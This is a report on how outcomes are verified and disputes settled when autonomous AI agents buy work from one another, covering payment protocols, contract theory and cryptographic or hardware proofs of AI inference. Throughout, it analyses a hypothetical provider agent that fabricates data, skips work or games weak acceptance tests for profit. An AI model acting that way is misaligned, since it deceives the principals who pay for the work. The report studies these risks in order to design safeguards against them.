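# Verifying outcomes and settling disputes in agreements between autonomous AI agents

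## How AI agents trade and what has to be verified

AI agents have begun to order work from one another and pay for it, often without a person approving each purchase. Either the client (the agent that orders and pays) or the provider (the agent that does the work) has to act first. A client that pays first may get nothing useful back, and a provider that delivers first may never be paid. They therefore need a procedure for deciding whether the provider did what it promised and for settling disputes. Each agent acts for a principal, a person or organisation that bears the loss when the procedure fails.

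*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines an agent as a large language model inside software that runs a loop. The model plans a step towards its goal, the software carries out the step using the available tools, and the model takes in the result and plans again. To trade, an agent also needs money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, uses the term "autonomous financial agent" only for a system that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions, interacts with outside systems, including other agents, and needs no human approval for each transaction. This excludes a shopping assistant that waits for someone to confirm each purchase.

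Agents usually spend from an allowance. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a developer loads an agent's digital wallet with stablecoins, tokens whose issuer pegs them to the dollar, and lets the agent spend them as it works. It might buy fresh web data, an answer from a stronger model, or a scan of some code for security flaws. Most of these purchases are more like using a vending machine than hiring someone. Mao and colleagues describe a fuller procedure on Virtuals, a platform on the Base blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). Two agents sign an agreement, the platform holds the payment and the deliverable, a separate agent compares the deliverable with the terms, and the money then goes to the provider or back to the client.

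### An example job and its stages

Suppose a client agent offers 100 dollars for a file of 1,000 current supplier prices, due by Friday. Looking up the prices costs the provider 60 dollars, for a profit of 40 dollars. Inventing 1,000 plausible prices costs 5 dollars, for a profit of 95 dollars if the client pays. Fabrication then earns the provider 55 dollars more than honest work. To remove that advantage, a settlement procedure has to cost a provider that invents its prices at least 55 dollars on average.

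A program can check the file format, count the rows and compare the delivery time with the deadline at almost no cost, but an invented file passes all of these checks. For 10 dollars, the client can have someone look up a sample of the rows again. That helps, but a mismatch on Saturday may only mean that the supplier has changed a price that was right on Thursday. The file doesn't show whether the provider looked up every price, since a row with 14.20 in it looks the same whether the number came from the supplier's website or from a guess, and some guesses will be correct. The provider can also invent only some of the prices. If costs scale with the number of rows, looking up 900 prices and inventing 100 saves 5.50 dollars, and a small sample may well miss the invented ones.

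The client also has an incentive to cheat, because once it has the file, it can keep a copy, declare the work faulty and ask for its money back.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the infrastructure for agent trade without a central platform, divide a job into six stages. For the supplier prices they would run like this:

1. Discovery. The client looks for a provider, perhaps in a public registry, and considers who it is, what it can do and how earlier clients rated it.
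2. Negotiation. The agents fix the price, the deadline and the acceptance test, which is the condition the delivered work must satisfy for payment to fall due. "1,000 rows in the right format by Friday" makes an easy acceptance test. "1,000 prices, each really looked up" is what the client wants, and it is much harder to test.
3. Execution. The provider looks up the prices, or makes them up.
4. Verification. Someone or something compares the file with the terms.
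5. Settlement. The 100 dollars go to the provider or back to the client, for good.
6. Dispute. A party that objects to the outcome presents its evidence, and the result feeds into the reputations that the next client will consult.

The later stages rely on escrow, oracles, evaluators and bonds. Escrow is money locked with a third party until a release condition holds. On a blockchain, the third party is often a smart contract, a program that holds funds and moves them by fixed rules. A smart contract can read only data on its own blockchain, so it can establish that Friday has passed but cannot open a supplier's website. An oracle is a mechanism that reports outside information to the contract, which acts on it whether or not it is true. The evaluator has the power to declare the job done or not done, and can be a person, a program, an AI model, a committee or the client itself. A bond is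 money that a participant puts up beforehand and loses if the procedure finds that it acted wrongly. In the price job, the client might lock 100 dollars in escrow, the provider might add a bond, and an evaluator would audit a sample and decide where both sums go.

Because evaluators make mistakes and some take bribes, "conforming work" here means work that actually meets what the parties agreed, whether or not the evaluator approves it. Sun and colleagues' main argument depends on the difference between conforming work and approved work. Every stage can function as designed while the job as a whole goes wrong. The registry correctly confirms the provider's identity, which is little guide to its competence, an authorised evaluator approves the file on thin evidence, and the escrow then pays for invented prices because the file was approved. An honest provider may also have no way to get paid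 if the only evaluator never responds.

### Authorised payment and delivered work

The payment protocols that agents use today deal with a narrower problem. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It revives code 402, "Payment Required", which according to Visa the web's engineers set aside in 1997 for online payments that never became routine. An agent requests a resource, the seller's server answers with code 402 and a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer the money. In the sequence that Coinbase documents, a service called a facilitator then checks the payment, the server does the work, the facilitator settles the payment on the blockchain, and the server returns the resource. The facilitator does not hold funds, as Cloudflare explains; it checks and broadcasts a transfer that the client has already signed. In this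 sequence the money moves before the client has seen what it bought. (The second version of the specification also describes an escrow flow, Sun and colleagues note.)

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with permission. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which secures what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. AP2's stated principles call for proof of the user's intent that the user cannot later deny, so that nobody has to infer that intent from the agent's behaviour. A draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, connects AP2 to a separate settlement process and states that it does not claim AP2 itself defines escrow, refunds or settlement.

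For the price job, an AP2 record could show that the principal authorised a payment of 100 dollars for 1,000 supplier prices, and an x402 record could show that the 100 dollars arrived. Neither would show where the prices came from. Sun and colleagues conclude that both protocols, and the newer Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, authorise payment without establishing that the work conforms. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* quotes a developer who said that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work" in a discussion of the draft escrow standard ERC-8183.

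Even when nobody cheats, a service can do the work without being paid, or a client can pay and get nothing. Sun and colleagues ran the reference version of x402 on a local test blockchain and injected faults. With the default order of steps, both faults they injected into settlement caused the service to complete a request without being paid. Requiring payment up front fixed this, but in both of the two other cases the client paid and got no service, and the retry they tested did not fix that. They designed these cases to fail, so the results don't measure how often such failures happen. Similar faults do occur in real projects. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 377 problem reports from 75 public software repositories and found nine about payment settlement. In one, the software kept the finished work available after settlement had failed. In another, a paid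 service ran once the payment had passed its check, although nobody had completed the transfer.

### How much agents really trade

Grigera Naón reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 percent of them were for less than ten cents.

A count like this is a poor measure of trade because the facilitator pays the network fee, so a seller can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth 44.1 million dollars, and traced whether the money ever left the group of wallets it started in. About 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round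 a closed loop. Another 64 percent stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. Some of these may be the internal bookkeeping of a platform with real customers, but the ledger alone can't confirm that. Only 15 percent reached anyone outside a known cluster. The value of independent trade was somewhere between 188,000 dollars, the amount that demonstrably reached a service in the public catalogue, and 20.3 million dollars, which is less than half the total.

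A real x402 payment may not come from an agent, since an ordinary script leaves the same trace. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6 and 7.5 percent looked like agent spending, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over about sixteen months. Hodge acknowledges that the method probably misses simple agents that buy one thing repeatedly, because it counts any payer that always pays the same price as a script. Hodge estimates that agents spent $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

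Much of the supply also looks experimental. Ling and colleagues found just 811 distinct recipients behind the 25,163 offers on Base in the main x402 catalogue. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96.

All this covers only x402, whose payments anyone can inspect. It leaves out card purchases by shopping agents and trade inside private platforms. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of over 3 million dollars for agent-to-agent transactions on Virtuals that had no escrow or verification, regardless of what the platform's procedure provides for. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that firms rarely connect their agents to one another deliberately and tightly restrict agents that deal with outsiders.

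The 100-dollar price job is at least a thousand times larger than most agent payments today. Verification hardly matters for a ten-cent purchase, because a client that gets rubbish loses ten cents and goes elsewhere, and any audit would cost more than it saved. Small losses add up, but slowly. In the 30 days that Jin and colleagues measured, the average buyer made 689 payments and spent about 38 dollars in total. Verification becomes worth its cost when a single job is large enough to be worth faking, and agents would have to take on such jobs to do more than buy data by the call.

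### Why the usual remedies fit badly

People who buy from strangers can ask their card company for a refund, leave a bad review or go to court. Agents' trades are often too small for any of these options. Jin and colleagues cite a standard American card fee of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. On the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents, that fee would be more than five times the price. Even the price of a 100-dollar job would not pay for many minutes of a professional's time.

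Speed also makes disputes harder to settle. Visa points out that the rules for card refunds assume a human pace and one clear order in dispute, whereas agents may transact thousands of times an hour and pass money along chains of other agents. By the time the client finds a false price, the provider may have spent its fee on data from several other sellers, and there is no settled way to reverse the chain of payments.

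Bad reviews work only if the reviewed party cannot easily take a new identity. Opening a new wallet costs almost nothing, so a provider with a ruined record can return with a clean one the same day. Public registries now contain hundreds of thousands of agent entries, but registering an agent under a name does not by itself limit how many names one party controls. Names that appear independent but are controlled by one party are called Sybil identities.

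No one can sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability, which deter employees, do not apply to agents with transient identities. A claim has to be made against a person or company. Visa says the responsible party could be the seller, the model's developer, the operator of the agent platform, or whoever gave the agent its instructions, but cannot say which. A client who received 1,000 invented prices may not know who any of these parties are and may have only a wallet address. Public registries let owners declare which agent address is theirs, but these declarations are voluntary and unverified, and Hodge finds that most participants do not make one.

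## Why some outcomes cannot be proved to a third party

A client can know that it received invented prices and still be unable to prove it. Suppose it phones twenty of the suppliers in the file, and eighteen quote a different price. The client is now fairly sure that the provider cheated. But an evaluator who wasn't on the calls has only the client's word for what the suppliers said, and the client could be lying to get its 100 dollars back.

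Economists call a fact observable if the parties themselves know it, and verifiable if they can prove it to a third party, such as a court. The distinction is central to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Maskin and Tirole, in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), trace back to Grossman and Hart (1986). In models like Hart and Moore's (1988), two parties sign a contract, each puts effort into the deal, and both later learn what the result is worth to each of them. A court can check whether they could have carried out a given action, but not what the action was worth to either party or how much effort each put in.

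Payment can depend only on verifiable facts, because whoever releases the money has to establish them. In the price job, the delivery time, the format and the number of rows are verifiable. Once the client has used the file, both sides may know whether it was any good, which makes its quality observable. The provider may be the only one who knows whether it looked up the prices, in which case that fact isn't even observable.

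*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which agents buy answers from AI models and resell them. An agent can check an answer before selling it, which makes an error less likely, but users cannot see whether it did. Users pay the same price for a good answer and a bad one, but they notice errors and leave. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if it costs no more than the future profit it protects, which is the reduction in the error rate times the discounted value of keeping the customer. If the agent and user will never deal again, that value is zero and the agent checks nothing. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of the underlying model, and users get that model's raw error rate, which is 20 percent for the cheaper model in the paper's example. Some users might pay extra for checked answers, but no seller can prove that it checked.

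### Checking only some of the time

The client can pay someone to find out what happened. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when this is worth the expense. In the paper's model, one party owes another a payment that both would like to tie to the payer's income. Only the payer knows that income, unless it pays for an audit that reveals it. Without an audit, the payer would always claim whichever income carried the smallest payment. The contract therefore sets a fixed sum, and a payer that wants to hand over less must have its income audited. The reduced payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than the fixed sum, or the payer would never request an audit.

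Townsend showed that, under fairly standard assumptions, the best contract of this type calls for an audit only when income falls below some threshold. Ordinary debt works this way, since the borrower either pays the agreed amount or declares bankruptcy and opens its books. An escrow that pays the provider in full unless the client requests and pays for an inspection would follow the same pattern.

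Townsend then found that auditing every claim of a low income can be wasteful. In an example with two possible incomes, a high earner that claims the low one loses everything if an audit exposes the lie. The high earner would therefore tell the truth even if the parties audited low claims only some of the time, and they would save the cost of the audits they skipped. They can audit less often when the penalty is harsher.

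The same reasoning gives a rule for the price job. Let p be the probability that the procedure catches an invented file, and D the penalty on top of the lost fee. A provider that invents its prices can expect to earn

(1 − p) × 100 − 5 − pD

dollars, against 40 dollars for honest work. Inventing is the worse choice if p × (100 + D) is more than 55, or in other words if D is more than 55/p − 100. The table shows the smallest penalty for several values of p. Its last column assumes that an audit costs 10 dollars and always exposes a completely invented file, so that the client needs to audit only a fraction p of its jobs.

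| Chance of catching an invented file | Penalty must exceed | Average audit cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,400 | $0.10 |
| 10% | $450 | $1.00 |
| 30% | $83.33 | $3.00 |
| 50% | $10 | $5.00 |
| 55% | $0 | $5.50 |

Very rare audits are a poor bargain here. Cutting the audit rate from 30 percent to 1 percent saves the client $2.90 a job but raises the necessary penalty from about $83 to $5,400, which the provider would have to post as a bond. If the provider has no money and can easily abandon its name, D is zero, and the client has to catch more than 55 percent of invented files.

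The client must also be bound to its audit rate. Once providers expect audits and work honestly, each audit seems to waste 10 dollars, and the client is tempted to skip it. Townsend assumes that a machine known to both parties picks the audits at random. Agents would need a random draw that neither side controls.

Townsend's audits never make mistakes, but real audits do, so honest providers sometimes pay the penalty too. Let f be the probability that the procedure condemns an honest file. Inventing prices is now unprofitable only if (p − f) × (100 + D) is more than 55, while an honest provider will take the job only if f × (100 + D) is less than 40. No penalty satisfies both conditions if f is more than about 42 percent of p. Auditing more often doesn't help, because it raises p and f by the same proportion.

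Suppose 2 percent of honestly collected prices are out of date by the time of the audit, and the provider loses its fee if the audit finds even one wrong row. A check of five random rows would reject about 10 percent of honest files, and a check of twenty would reject about 33 percent. With twenty rows, an honest provider would lose an average of 33 dollars of its 40-dollar profit, before any penalty. The client could tolerate a few wrong rows, but then the provider could invent a few without losing its fee.

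### Evidence that is expensive to fake

Instead of auditing, the client can ask for evidence. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies the case in which the outcome is public but one party can falsify it at a cost. Among contracts that give that party no reason to falsify, the best has a fixed payment over the lower range of outcomes. Above that range, the payment rises with the outcome, but by less than a dollar for each additional dollar. A party gains less from faking the outcome when the payment depends less on it.

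A weak link is not much use in the price job. Looking up a price costs 6 cents and inventing one costs half a cent. If the client pays by the row, any rate above half a cent makes invented rows profitable, and at any rate below 6 cents an honest provider loses money. The client needs to make faking more expensive. It could demand a saved copy of every supplier's page, for instance. If forging these copies brought the cost of an invented file to 35 dollars, a 30 percent chance of detection would be enough, with no penalty beyond the lost fee. (The cheat would expect 70 − 35 = 35 dollars, less than the 40 dollars for honest work.)

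This works only if the evidence is easy for honest providers to supply and hard to forge. Screenshots and activity logs used to take some work to forge, but a forger can now use a language model to produce a plausible log with almost no effort.

Lacker also found that the best contract may allow some falsification. For example, eliminating the last few invented rows in a dataset could cost a client more than it would gain.

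### Paying for the part that can be measured

Many jobs produce some results that a program can check and others that nobody can. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why strongly rewarding only the checkable results can be worse than offering no reward. Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers to improve her own performance rating.

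In the formal result, a building contractor divides time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over the details, which the homeowner can't. Without any care the job is worthless. The contractor needs extra pay only to work beyond a certain point. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, however small, only the hours spent on punctuality earn the contractor more, so the contractor spends none on care and the job is worthless. Under a fixed fee the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

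In less extreme cases a bonus can make sense. Its size depends on the value of a little more measured work, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more, the best bonus can be negative. For example, a client who pays extra for delivery by Wednesday might get the file two days early but filled with guesses.

The fixed fee works in this model because the contractor will do some work without being rewarded for it, which may not be true of AI agents. Under a fixed fee, a provider that cares only about profit has no reason to spend 60 dollars looking up prices. An agent trained to follow instructions might do the work anyway, which experiments could test.

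Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestion is easier to apply. They found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks in another. A client could pay one agent by the row to clean and format the file, and buy the prices from a provider the client audits.

### Getting the parties to reveal what they know

If both parties know how good the work is, a contract might be able to make them reveal it. Moore and Repullo worked out a general way to do this in 1988, and Maskin and Tirole extended it. Suppose that a good file is worth 150 dollars to the client and a bad one 20 dollars, and that both agents know which it is. They have agreed on a price of 100 dollars for a good file and 10 dollars for a bad one, so the client would like to call every file bad. A simplified version of Maskin and Tirole's mechanism would run as follows:

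1. The client announces what the file is worth. If the provider accepts this, the client pays the matching price.
2. If the provider challenges the announcement, the client pays it a fine of 500 dollars.
3. A client that called the file bad now chooses between keeping it and giving it up for 50 dollars. If the client keeps the file, it must be worth more than 20 dollars, and the challenge succeeds. If the client takes the money, the challenge fails and the provider pays 1,000 dollars to an outsider.

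A client with a good file would keep it, because 150 dollars is more than 50, and a client with a bad file would take the money. The provider can therefore safely challenge a lie but would lose by challenging the truth. The client foresees this and tells the truth from the start, so nobody pays a fine. An outsider can verify what the client announced and which option it chose, and doesn't need to judge the file.

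Maskin and Tirole used such mechanisms to argue that parties can often do as well as they would if they could describe every contingency in advance. The parties must be able to forecast their possible gains and losses and, in the basic version, commit not to renegotiate. The commitment matters because after a failed challenge, both sides would rather split the 1,000 dollars than give it to an outsider.

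The mechanism fails at the third step for a digital file. The client can keep a copy, so it would take the 50 dollars whatever the file was worth. Every challenge would then fail, and providers would stop making them.

The mechanism also can't reveal a fact that makes no difference to the parties, because it works by offering them choices that depend on what they value. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a widget that comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if not, where nobody cares about the colour. The contract can use the colour only if the parties thought to mention it beforehand. Similarly, the mechanism can't reveal whether the provider looked up 14.20 or guessed it correctly, because the number is worth the same to the client either way.

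Even without these problems, Moore and Repullo's mechanism requires both parties to know the facts and each to be certain that the other knows them. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that arbitrarily small departures from this condition are enough to stop the mechanism from producing even approximately truthful answers.

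Suppose, for example, that each agent has a one percent chance of misjudging the file. The provider thinks the file is good, but the client announces that it is bad. If clients always report what they believe, this client must be among the few that misjudged the file. If the provider challenged, the client would take the 50 dollars and the provider would lose 500 dollars overall, so the provider keeps quiet. But if providers keep quiet, a client that knows the file is good can call it bad and pay 10 dollars, which gives clients a reason to stop reporting honestly.

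Aghion and colleagues show that every mechanism played in stages has this weakness if its goal is not "Maskin monotonic". Roughly, a goal is monotonic if an outcome that is right in one situation is also right in any other situation where nobody likes it less compared with the alternatives. Paying 10 dollars for a bad file and 100 for a good one is not monotonic, because the client likes the 10-dollar deal even better when the file is good, yet the goal then requires a price of 100.

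*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism on people in a laboratory. In a substantial number of cases they did not tell the truth, even when buyer and seller both knew exactly what the good was worth. Software agents might follow the mechanism's logic more reliably, but they would still face the problem of small doubts, because two agents that inspect the same file will not always agree about its quality.

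When the facts can't be verified, a contract can still specify who decides. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) describes ownership as a bundle of rights to make decisions about an asset. For money in escrow, the important right is the power to release it. A client with that power can refuse to pay for good work, and a provider with it can collect payment regardless of what it delivers. Giving the decision to an evaluator avoids both problems, but others then need a way to tell whether the evaluator decided correctly.

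### What an approval on a blockchain proves

A blockchain keeps a public record of the evaluator's decision that is very hard to alter, so anyone can verify that a particular address approved a particular job. Sun and colleagues examined whether the record also shows that the approval was right. They start from the draft escrow standard ERC-8183, under which a provider submits a reference to its work. The reference may be just a label or a web address that isn't tied to the contents of the file.

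In their Proposition 1, T is the settlement record, and Y is 1 if the work conforms and 0 if it doesn't. In one possible world, the provider stores 1,000 real prices at the agreed web address, so Y = 1, and the evaluator approves them. In another, the provider stores 1,000 invented prices at the same address, so Y = 0, but the evaluator still approves them. Both worlds follow the protocol's rules and leave the same T. According to the proposition, if the record's format allows two such worlds, T cannot determine whether the approval was wrongful.

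Any procedure that uses only T has the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both. The approval was right in one world and wrong in the other, so the answer is wrong in at least one of them. This holds whether a court, a program or an AI model reads the record, and however capable the reader is.

This is close to a tautology, and its importance depends on whether real records leave both possibilities open. Approvals can still be useful evidence. If an evaluator has been right nine times out of ten on similar jobs, its approval is a good reason to expect conforming work. But that track record has to be established from evidence other than T, and it can't settle a dispute about a particular file.

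Sun and colleagues propose two changes. The reference should be a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. In practice, different files have different fingerprints. The record should also include a proof that the file passes a test the parties fixed in advance. The two worlds can then no longer produce the same record, at least as far as that test is concerned.

One experiment used the unchanged ERC-8183 escrow on a local test blockchain, with jobs that required the provider to compute a document's fingerprint. When payment depended only on approval from the right address, the escrow paid for all 12 faulty submissions. When the evaluator was a program that recomputed the fingerprint on the blockchain, the escrow paid for none of them. The recomputation made settlement use about 3 to 21 times as much gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. These jobs were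 ideal for automatic checking because a program can verify every part of the answer.

Public records today often don't show which job a review of an agent is about, even when the review itself is intact. Sun and colleagues examined the first 10,000 agent identities in a registry on Ethereum and found feedback on 628 of them. They retrieved 223 of the feedback documents, and 198 matched the fingerprints on the blockchain, which shows that those documents hadn't been altered since the fingerprints were recorded. But the fields meant for a task or job number were empty in all 219 documents that they could parse.

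For the price job, a fingerprint and an agreed test would settle any argument about the format or the number of rows, but not about whether the provider looked up the prices, because a correct guess leaves the same fingerprint as a real lookup. To settle that, the record would have to cover how the provider obtained each price. Even a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs, would not by itself show that those inputs came from the suppliers.

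## Terms and proofs that a machine can check

A program can settle a job only if the parties have written their acceptance test in a form it can run. For the price job, the agents might agree that the file must arrive by 17:00 on Friday and have one row for each of the 1,000 products on the client's list, with a supplier, a positive price and the time of the lookup in each row. Anyone who runs this test on the same data gets the same answer.

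Even a short test is easy to get wrong. Sun and colleagues use a sorting job as their reference case. The client pays for an ordered list that contains exactly the elements of an input the parties fixed beforehand. If the test checked only the order, an empty list would pass.

*VCAP* (Stone, 2026), a draft settlement standard from the vendor SwarmSync.AI, lets the client name a web address, a part of the page to read and a piece of text that must appear there. An evaluator opens the page, signs a result of pass or fail and attaches a log of its steps. If no result arrives in time (30 minutes by default), a human decides. Matching text is a weak test, since a page can contain the right words and nothing else of value. The provider's delivery message also has fields that specify what the evaluator should check, including an option to skip the automated check. A marketplace that simply follows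 these fields lets the provider choose how its own work is tested.

Who can start the test also matters. In Sun and colleagues' escrow experiment, the program that stopped every faulty payment let through payment for just 8 of 16 correct submissions when only the evaluator could call it, and for all 16 when the provider could call it too.

A test of the file can't show how the provider made it, and sometimes that is what the client is paying for. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that the customer of a hosted AI model receives text and nothing else. The customer can't tell which model wrote it, or whether the server used a cheaper version or cut the answer short. Solberg writes the claim that the server has to support as

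y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, x the prompt, W the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and r a random seed that the server did not choose. The server publishes a commitment to W, a kind of fingerprint, so that it can't switch models later. There are four main ways to check the claim.

### Running it again

The most direct check is to repeat the computation with the same weights, prompt and seed and compare the answers. A client that does this itself doesn't need to trust anyone else. But the check takes about as much compute as the original run, and a client that could easily supply that compute might not have hired anyone.

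An AI model can also give different outputs for the same input. Computers round the results of most arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order a server uses can depend on how many requests it is processing at once. A tiny difference can change one token (a word or piece of a word), and with it every later token. *DiFR* (2025) is one of several verification methods that allow for these differences. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that such methods work when the verifier has the model's weights, the full prompt and the seed, which the customer of a closed model never has.

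### Zero-knowledge proofs

To check a cryptographic proof, the verifier takes the prompt, the answer, the commitment and the proof, and returns accept or reject. It doesn't repeat the computation or need the model's weights.

To build the proof, the provider writes the computation as a long list of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. A hash of those commitments determines random challenges, which the provider can't know until it has committed. A provider that altered even one step would almost certainly fail them. Solberg puts the soundness error, roughly the chance that a false claim gets through, at 2⁻¹⁰³.

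The client has to trust the mathematics and the software, and the software can contain subtle mistakes. Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime near 2³¹, so large numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. If an equation could hold modulo the prime but not in ordinary arithmetic, a provider could change the computation and still pass the check. To rule this out, Solberg had to prove limits on the size of the numbers in every equation.

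Such proofs have quickly become faster to generate. *DiFR* cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In December 2025, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* still described such proofs as infeasible for interactive use. In November 2026, Solberg reported proving a 4,096-token sequence through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

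Suppose the provider in the price job makes one such model call for each price. Proving all 1,000 calls would take one graphics processor about 26 hours and cost $64, more than the provider's $40 profit. Rerunning the calls would cost about $1.40 at the same rates.

Each Sable proof leaks a little about the model, which means it isn't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters and produces about 18.8 MB of proof per request, but under its default policy a proof covers only one token of the answer. Song reports that proving with FlashProve takes around 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same input.

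Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. In Solberg's main test, that version's preferred next token matched the original model's 86.3 percent of the time. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and arithmetic tests.

Song's proposal leaves the provider's normal server unchanged and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the work. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, Song sets σ to one half and makes 105 checks in each of three groups, so a provider who corrupts half the work in a group goes undetected with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. That is low enough to protect against an attacker who tries an enormous number of times. However, a provider can skip just under half of the work on every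 request and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10 percent takes 691 checks per group and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs.

Proofs take less computation if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along one path through the network. The verifier needs about 12 milliseconds. An earlier full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds to produce. The faster method assumes that a different computation would produce noticeably different values, which is much harder to be sure of than the security of a hash function.

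These proofs would help in markets like the one Iyidogan and Ozkes modelled, where sellers couldn't prove they had checked an answer before reselling it. A seller could use such a proof to show that it ran a named checking model on the answer. The buyer would still have to decide whether that model's checks were any good.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The verifier checks the signature on this attestation and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected. Sun and colleagues note that the attestation must also cover the delivered result. Otherwise a provider could run the right program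 once and attach the signature to a file from somewhere else.

The computation runs only once, without equations or challenges, so this approach should add far less overhead than a cryptographic proof. But it ties the provider to particular chips. Song notes that the scheme for graphics processors doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

The client now has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song says this includes trusting its root keys, the firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. The provider often has the machine in its own building and a financial reason to attack it. If the provider extracts the signing key, it can attest to any result, and the signatures will look normal.

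### Accepting a result unless someone objects

Under the fourth method, called "optimistic" verification, the provider posts its result with a bond, and the result stands unless a challenger disputes it before a deadline. A challenger reruns the work and points to an error. The two sides then compare their records at the halfway point, move to the half in which they first differ, and repeat. For a computation of a million steps, about 20 rounds reduce the dispute to a single step, which a referee or a smart contract can run. The loser forfeits its bond.

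When nobody objects, this method adds almost no overhead beyond the delay. It requires a computation that gives the same result every time, and at least one honest challenger who has the weights and inputs and responds before the deadline. The referee must also be able to rerun the disputed step. It can rerun a multiplication, but it can't recreate an agent's past visit to a supplier's website, so disputes about outside facts usually go to a vote.

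Finding an honest challenger is harder than it sounds, because of a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Let c be the cost of checking a result, R the reward for finding an error, and q the share of results that are wrong. Checking pays only if

qR > c

With a 10-dollar audit and a 100-dollar reward, challengers earn money only if more than 10 percent of the files are bad. When providers are honest, challengers have the same reason to stop checking as a client that pays for its own audits, and once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again. The share of invented files may hover around 10 percent. Raising the reward to 1,000 dollars lowers this to 1 percent, but then each provider has to post a bond of at least 1,000 dollars for a 100-dollar job. If four challengers check every file and only the fastest collects the 100-dollar reward, each needs 40 percent of the files to be bad to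 break even.

A platform can instead plant false results and reward whoever finds them. This encourages people to keep checking, but the platform still has to pay for the checks. If it plants false files in 10 percent of jobs and offers a reward of 100 dollars, it pays an average of 10 dollars for each file a challenger checks, which is the same as the audit would have cost.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

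All four methods check a computation after it has happened. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking each action before it happens. The provider's agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and any private documents and is the agent's only way to act on the outside world. For every action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that it complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and, if it is wrong, blocks the action and sends the agent an error message.

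The contract is a formal document. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that releases the escrow, a deadline, and the list of tools that the agent may use. Each tool comes with a model, which is a description of everything that might happen while the tool runs. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the model, using the tool with input i in situation s could lead to situation s′, and let C(s′) mean that the clauses hold in s′. The agent has to prove that

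for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)

The agent must prove this for every situation s consistent with what it can see, since some information may be hidden from it. It must also show that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, an action that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, because any statement about all outcomes is true when there are none.

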